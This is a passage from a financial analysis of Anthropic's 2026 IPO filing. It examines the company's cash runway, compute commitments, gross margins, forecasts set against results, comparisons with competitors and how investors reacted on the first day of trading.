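Ortutay's warning therefore looks too strong for a company that has just raised $117.6 billion. Even if Anthropic suddenly lost half its revenue, it would have more than two years to leave contracts, cut costs and negotiate. In the no-growth case, the share sales alone would let it operate for about 21 months longer.

Kahn's point holds up better under this test. Without growth, Anthropic would reach 2031 with no cash and another $449 billion of commitments. It would be in trouble long before then, because lenders and suppliers would foresee the problem and might refuse it new credit. Anthropic can survive a bad year or two on its savings, but it can't pay for everything it has ordered unless its customers eventually spend far more than they do now.

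### The case for them

Mowshowitz is much more optimistic, and thinks Anthropic will need even more computing than it has ordered. He also points out that Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised, which corrects earlier estimates. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without producing any cumulative free cash flow, but most of that money turned out to be in the bank.

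Existing customers were also spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, based on the net revenue retention rate of about 900% that Rijo reported. According to Tully, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year before. Very few large customers seem to have left, though Kahn is right that they can.

The weakness of this case is that Anthropic built up its savings before most of its bills arrived. At its third-quarter rate, it would spend a little over half as much on computing in a year as it has committed to pay in the next 12 months. Its past care with money doesn't rule out that it has now signed too many contracts.

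*What the Anthropic IPO Really Means for the AI Trade* (Lango, 2026) falls between the two positions. Lango, who writes an investment newsletter, is bullish about AI but asks what happens if the technology improves on schedule and the earnings arrive a year late.

Anthropic could probably afford that delay. If its revenue stayed flat for a year and then grew by 59% a year, with other cash costs staying at 27% of revenue, its cash would fall by about $92 billion by September 2029. That would leave around $150 billion, and its cash would then start to recover. Shareholders who had bought at a price that assumed faster growth might still lose a lot of money, even though Anthropic had paid every supplier on time.

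## Whether the filing lets investors measure the AI race

An "AI race" can mean competition for customers, for computers or for the most capable model. Anthropic's accounts can help investors learn a lot about its customers, something about its computers, and very little about how its models compare with others.

Commentators had hoped the filing would reveal more. After the August contracts, Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* noted that Anthropic had reportedly made two computing deals of this size in five days. Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* considered both deals alongside the coming prospectus and asked what it costs to compete at the frontier of AI. A Reuters report of 1 June, republished by Euronext, suggested that the first AI company to list could set the template for valuing the others. PitchBook expected "the first audited look at frontier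 AI unit economics at scale", meaning what a company earns and spends on each piece of business.

On 29 September, four weeks before the public filing, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single quarter, and both figures were almost exactly right. Its $518 billion figure for computing was far below the $895.4 billion of commitments that Anthropic reported in November, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and perhaps because the two totals count different things.

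### Forecasts and results

In its forecast, published on 9 June, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would have a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. PitchBook subtracted computing costs from revenue, taking the costs from a CNBC report that cited an unnamed source.

| | Forecast in June | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue, second quarter | $0.56 | $0.48 |
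| Revenue left after computing, second quarter | 44% | 52% |
| Revenue for all of 2026 | $35–44 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Existing customers' spending, as a share of a year earlier | 140–170% | About 900% |
| Second-quarter operating result after stock pay | Possibly a loss | $974 million profit |

PitchBook underestimated Anthropic's growth in particular. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

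PitchBook was right to be cautious about the second quarter. SpaceX was still charging Anthropic a discounted price for computing then, so PitchBook called the third quarter the real test. Anthropic's computing cost rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, slightly above PitchBook's forecast for the second quarter.

Investors were more optimistic than PitchBook. In August, many of them told the Financial Times that they expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026). They also expected annualized revenue of $100–120 billion by the end of the year. Sacra's estimate for the end of October was $80 billion, so annualized revenue would have to grow 25% in two months to reach the bottom of that range.

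### From gross margin to the value of the company

PitchBook also estimated what Anthropic would be worth at different gross margins:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed to justify the May valuation | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
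| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

By PitchBook's method, Anthropic's margin for the first nine months of 2026 was 43%, which fits the base case, but the IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well into the bull case.

PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation, assuming that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year afterwards. Value rises in proportion to cash flow in this method, so a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about $187–210 billion. If Anthropic kept 30–35% of its revenue as free cash flow, as PitchBook assumed in its base case, it would need revenue of roughly $530–700 billion in 2030 to reach that higher valuation. At the bull case's 40–45%, it would need $415–525 billion.

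Most of these amounts are higher than the $487 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic would need by the end of 2030 to cover its commitments with half of that revenue. Anthropic could therefore pay all its suppliers and still disappoint its shareholders.

As PitchBook pointed out, a prospectus can test the margin in this calculation but not the revenue. Only later results can do that.

PitchBook had listed events that would change its view of the shares, and two of the favourable ones happened. Anthropic reported an official profit in at least one quarter, and its annualized revenue was above $65 billion at pricing if Sacra's estimate is right. The founders also received a special share with 50.1% of the votes, which met one of PitchBook's unfavourable conditions. The nine-month margin was 43%, between PitchBook's triggers of 35% and 45%.

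### Revenue

Revenue is the simplest of the new measures, but 88% of Anthropic's revenue since the start of 2025 is unaudited. Auditors have checked the $4.6 billion for 2025. The other $33.2 billion is from the first nine months of 2026, and auditors normally only review such interim figures, which is a lighter check than an audit. Investors will therefore not get PitchBook's "audited look" until the 2026 annual accounts, which should come out in early 2027.

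The filing did clear up a common confusion about Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Invezz's *Anthropic files for IPO, setting up AI showdown with OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) gave annual revenue of $10 billion, more than twice the true figure. The $10 billion was probably annualized revenue, which is often the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When a company is growing this fast, that number is much higher at the end of the year than the year's actual revenue. PitchBook put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025.

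Two companies can also record the same sale differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while one that reports net revenue records $70. Both end up with the same profit, but the first reports 43% more revenue. According to PitchBook, Anthropic reports sales through cloud companies on a gross basis. Anyone comparing its revenue with OpenAI's needs to know which method OpenAI uses.

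### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook's version subtracts the whole computing bill, including training. It therefore understates the true margin, unless the direct costs it leaves out, such as the cloud companies' share of sales, are large enough to offset the difference.

These costs are hard to separate because the same chip may serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night. TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public, and it could be the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its computers as a single pool and moves capacity between research, training, internal use and customers.

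The table shows the gross margin for different shares of computing spent on customers. It ignores all other direct costs.

| Share of computing spent on customers | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |

Anthropic fit PitchBook's bull case in both quarters if 75% of its computing served customers, but had fallen into the base case by the third quarter if all of it did. The two cases differ by hundreds of billions of dollars in value, and investors can't tell from the total computing cost which one applies.

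The change between quarters is just as uncertain. If customers used 75% of the computing in the second quarter and 62% in the third, the gross margin was 64% in both quarters, and all of the increase in computing cost per dollar of revenue came from research and training.

Companies' margins are also hard to compare. One company might count the cost of answering free users' questions as a cost of sales, and another might call it marketing. PitchBook also imagined OpenAI reporting a margin of 25% after Anthropic had reported 44%. Investors might conclude that Anthropic was the better business, or that its margin was temporarily high and would fall towards OpenAI's.

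### Revenue per dollar of computing

This measure is revenue divided by computing cost. In the second quarter it was $11.6 billion ÷ $5.6 billion, or about $2.1.

| Quarter | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | About $0.56 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 |

The 2025 figure comes from TechSpot's report that revenue grew by 1,368%, and computing and infrastructure costs by 300%, in the year to the second quarter. TechSpot concluded that serving Claude was getting cheaper much faster than demand was rising. That may be true, but the ratio would also have improved if Anthropic had used a smaller share of its computing for training or sold more of its expensive models.

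The price of computers also affects the ratio. About half of the third quarter's computing was short-term. If short-term capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity, the quarter's computing would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-term prices instead of $9.9 billion, and the ratio would have been $2.1 again. This comparison slightly favors the third quarter, because some of the second quarter's capacity was also short-term. Still, Anthropic may have used its computers just as well in both quarters and paid more for them in the third.

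Investors who look only at this ratio can also miss large gains in efficiency. According to TechSpot, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If Anthropic's own computing cost per task also fell by 40%, each dollar of computing completed two thirds more tasks but brought in the same revenue, because all the savings went to customers.

### Committed spending

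Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. This total can be a misleading measure of Anthropic's position in the race for computers, because it depends on how long the contracts last as well as how much Anthropic pays each year. A company that signs a five-year contract for $50 billion pays $10 billion a year, while one that signs a 15-year contract for $100 billion pays $6.7 billion. The first will probably have more computers to use next year, despite having half the commitments.

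Readers of the October filing also disagreed about the total, which TechSpot put at more than $600 billion.

The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026 is more useful for comparing companies, because it excludes the long contracts for buildings and power. But it measures what Anthropic expects to pay for computing, not how much it can use. Patience expects the first quarterly report after the listing to show how much of the capacity is in service. A late data centre would lower Anthropic's spending, which someone unaware of the delay could mistake for caution.

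### Comparing Anthropic with its competitors

Before the filing, people comparing AI companies mostly had to use valuations and estimates of annualized revenue. PitchBook's comparison in June included these four:

| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
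| xAI, owned by SpaceX | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |
| Safe Superintelligence, a research company | $32 billion | None | – |

Investors can now replace the first row with detailed accounts, but not the second or the fourth. For OpenAI, they have only press reports of its 2025 accounts. Comparing OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.9 billion with Anthropic's $1.3 billion loss for the first nine months of 2026 would make Anthropic look better than it should, because the periods differ. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's computing costs alone exceeded its revenue by $1.9 billion. OpenAI's results may also have improved a great deal since 2025.

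The net losses are even less useful for comparison, because a rising valuation can inflate them.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon publish far more than OpenAI, but their main figures for AI spending measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Problem when comparing it with Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Money a company spends on buildings and equipment in a period | Anthropic rents nearly all of its computers, so it has hardly any |
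| Cloud backlog | Payments that customers have promised to a cloud company | It is future income, and some of it comes from Anthropic |
| Purchase and lease commitments | Payments a company has promised to its suppliers | It covers the whole business, including Amazon's warehouses |

If one company buys its computers and another rents identical ones, the buyer looks far ahead on capital expenditure and far behind on commitments. For example, if Meta buys $10 billion of chips, it reports $10 billion of capital expenditure and, once it has paid, has no commitment left for those chips. If Anthropic rents identical chips for five years at $2.5 billion a year, it reports a commitment of $12.5 billion and no capital expenditure.

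Anthropic's contract with Amazon equals about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog. An investor who measured the industry's spending by adding that backlog to Anthropic's commitments would count the contract twice. The same double counting would occur with Microsoft's and Google's backlogs. Meta builds data centres mainly for its own products, so an investor can't judge its AI effort from a backlog.

SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and rents computers to it. In the third quarter, Anthropic appears to have paid SpaceX at an annual rate of about $20 billion, more than six times PitchBook's June estimate of xAI's annualized revenue. An investor who ranked AI companies by revenue might conclude that SpaceX was catching up with Anthropic, even though much of SpaceX's revenue growth came from Anthropic's rent.

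### What investors can't learn from accounts

A model's capability affects revenue slowly, alongside many other factors. A company with a weaker model can gain sales when its competitors run out of computing capacity, and a high price can reduce sales of a better model. In August, TechSpot cited the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that Anthropic's top model cost more than two and a half times as much to use as OpenAI's flagship. Investors need outside tests like this to tell whether customers are paying for better models. They need them often because accounts come out once a quarter, and PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months.

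Quarterly totals can hide important events too. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two investors told the Financial Times that this slowed revenue growth that month. Yet the second quarter was Anthropic's most profitable of the year so far, and nobody could have spotted the interruption from the quarter's revenue alone.

**Research progress** is even harder to see. Anthropic told investors that Claude helps to run experiments, generate training data, automate safety audits and write code for its successors. The company considers this one of its biggest structural advantages. The accounts record what the computers for that work cost, but a failed experiment costs as much as one that leads to a much better model.

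**Contract prices** are often secret, as in Anthropic's chip lease. A company that negotiates a 20% discount can afford a quarter more computers than a competitor paying full price with the same budget, but the two would look equal in a comparison of spending.

The filing also describes a legal risk that Anthropic couldn't reliably express as a dollar amount. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that nobody yet knows when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organization that uses it, and that insurance may not cover some of the resulting claims.

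Private rivals leave the largest gap in what investors can measure. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so investors can't follow its progress through sales even if it publishes its accounts. For companies like this, people still have to search other companies' filings, as they once did for Anthropic. In July, capefearadvisors found that one investment fund valued its Anthropic holding at $134 million, about 18% of the fund's assets. Such a figure is the fund's estimate of what its stake is worth and doesn't include the company's sales, costs or contracts.

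### How investors responded

Anthropic set its IPO price 6% above the top of the range and sold 19% more shares than planned. *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that on 19 November, the first day of trading, the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion before the shares closed about 17% above the IPO price. That put the closing price at about $97. The wider market fell that day, with the Nasdaq down 2.25% and the Dow Jones down 2.19%.

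Garfinkle gave two valuations at the close, $1.27 trillion and $1.76 trillion. The higher one is almost certainly "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The $490 billion difference is about five billion shares at $97 each. The IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion was also fully diluted, so the comparable figure at the close is $1.76 trillion, a rise of 17%. Using $1.27 trillion instead would wrongly show a fall.

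Investors paid about as much for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue at the IPO as they had when the company was private. The May valuation was 20.5 times annualized revenue. The IPO valuation was about 19 times Sacra's estimate for the end of October, and the valuation at the first day's close was about 22 times. The company's value therefore rose mainly because its revenue did. This is consistent with the filing, which confirmed rapid growth but left the value of future revenue uncertain.

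There is little sign that Anthropic's filing affected OpenAI's plans. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing on 8 June, but by August it was considering a 2027 listing, according to a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not list for now because of the dispute over whether AI threatens humanity's survival, 凤凰网 reported. Both reports came before Anthropic's public filing, so neither the prospectus nor the share price can explain the delay. If OpenAI lists, its investors will be able to ask why its margins differ from Anthropic's.

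The effect on suppliers is also unclear. Lambda is private, and Nscale was still preparing its own listing a week before Anthropic's shares began trading. Shares in larger suppliers had other reasons to move, including the falling market and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. PitchBook had expected Anthropic's margin to make investors reconsider CoreWeave's value. But CoreWeave's bond yields were already high by the morning of 19 November, so lenders had become nervous before anyone could trade Anthropic's shares.

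### Why the share price is weak evidence of good disclosure

Many of the investors who paid $83 a share had wanted to buy before they could read the filing. In August, they were expecting a valuation of $2 trillion, though they knew little about Anthropic's contracts and had not seen its third-quarter loss. Strong demand in November could therefore mean that the prospectus gave them enough information, or that they had already decided to buy.

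Anthropic's share price also moved far more on the first day of trading than any new information, including about its commitments, could explain. The company's valuation fell by more than $240 billion between its peak and the close, about three times the combined value of the Nscale and Lambda contracts.

The public offering made up about 6% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price of every share. An investor who thought Anthropic had disclosed too little could decline to buy, but could do little to lower the price. Betting against a newly listed company usually means borrowing its shares, which can be difficult and expensive when so few are available.

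A company can get a higher price by leaving something out of its filing. If Anthropic had failed to mention that a large data centre would open a year late, buyers would have overpaid, and a strong first day of trading would have resulted from poor disclosure. Clear information about a bad contract could lower the price while leaving investors better informed.

Joe Fath of the venture capital firm Eclipse told Garfinkle that it was especially important for Anthropic to trade well "to support the 'AI trade'", meaning investors' wider bet on AI companies. If other AI companies' shares depend on Anthropic's, investors who hold them have a reason to hope Anthropic's price is high, whatever the prospectus contains.

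The share price's reaction to later disclosures would be better evidence. The SEC's comment letters may reveal more about contracts Anthropic had signed before it sold the shares, and the next quarterly report may show which of the promised capacity has arrived. If the price moves sharply on facts that Anthropic knew in November, the prospectus probably left out something that mattered to investors. A small reaction would be harder to interpret, because investors might already have known the facts or might not care about them.
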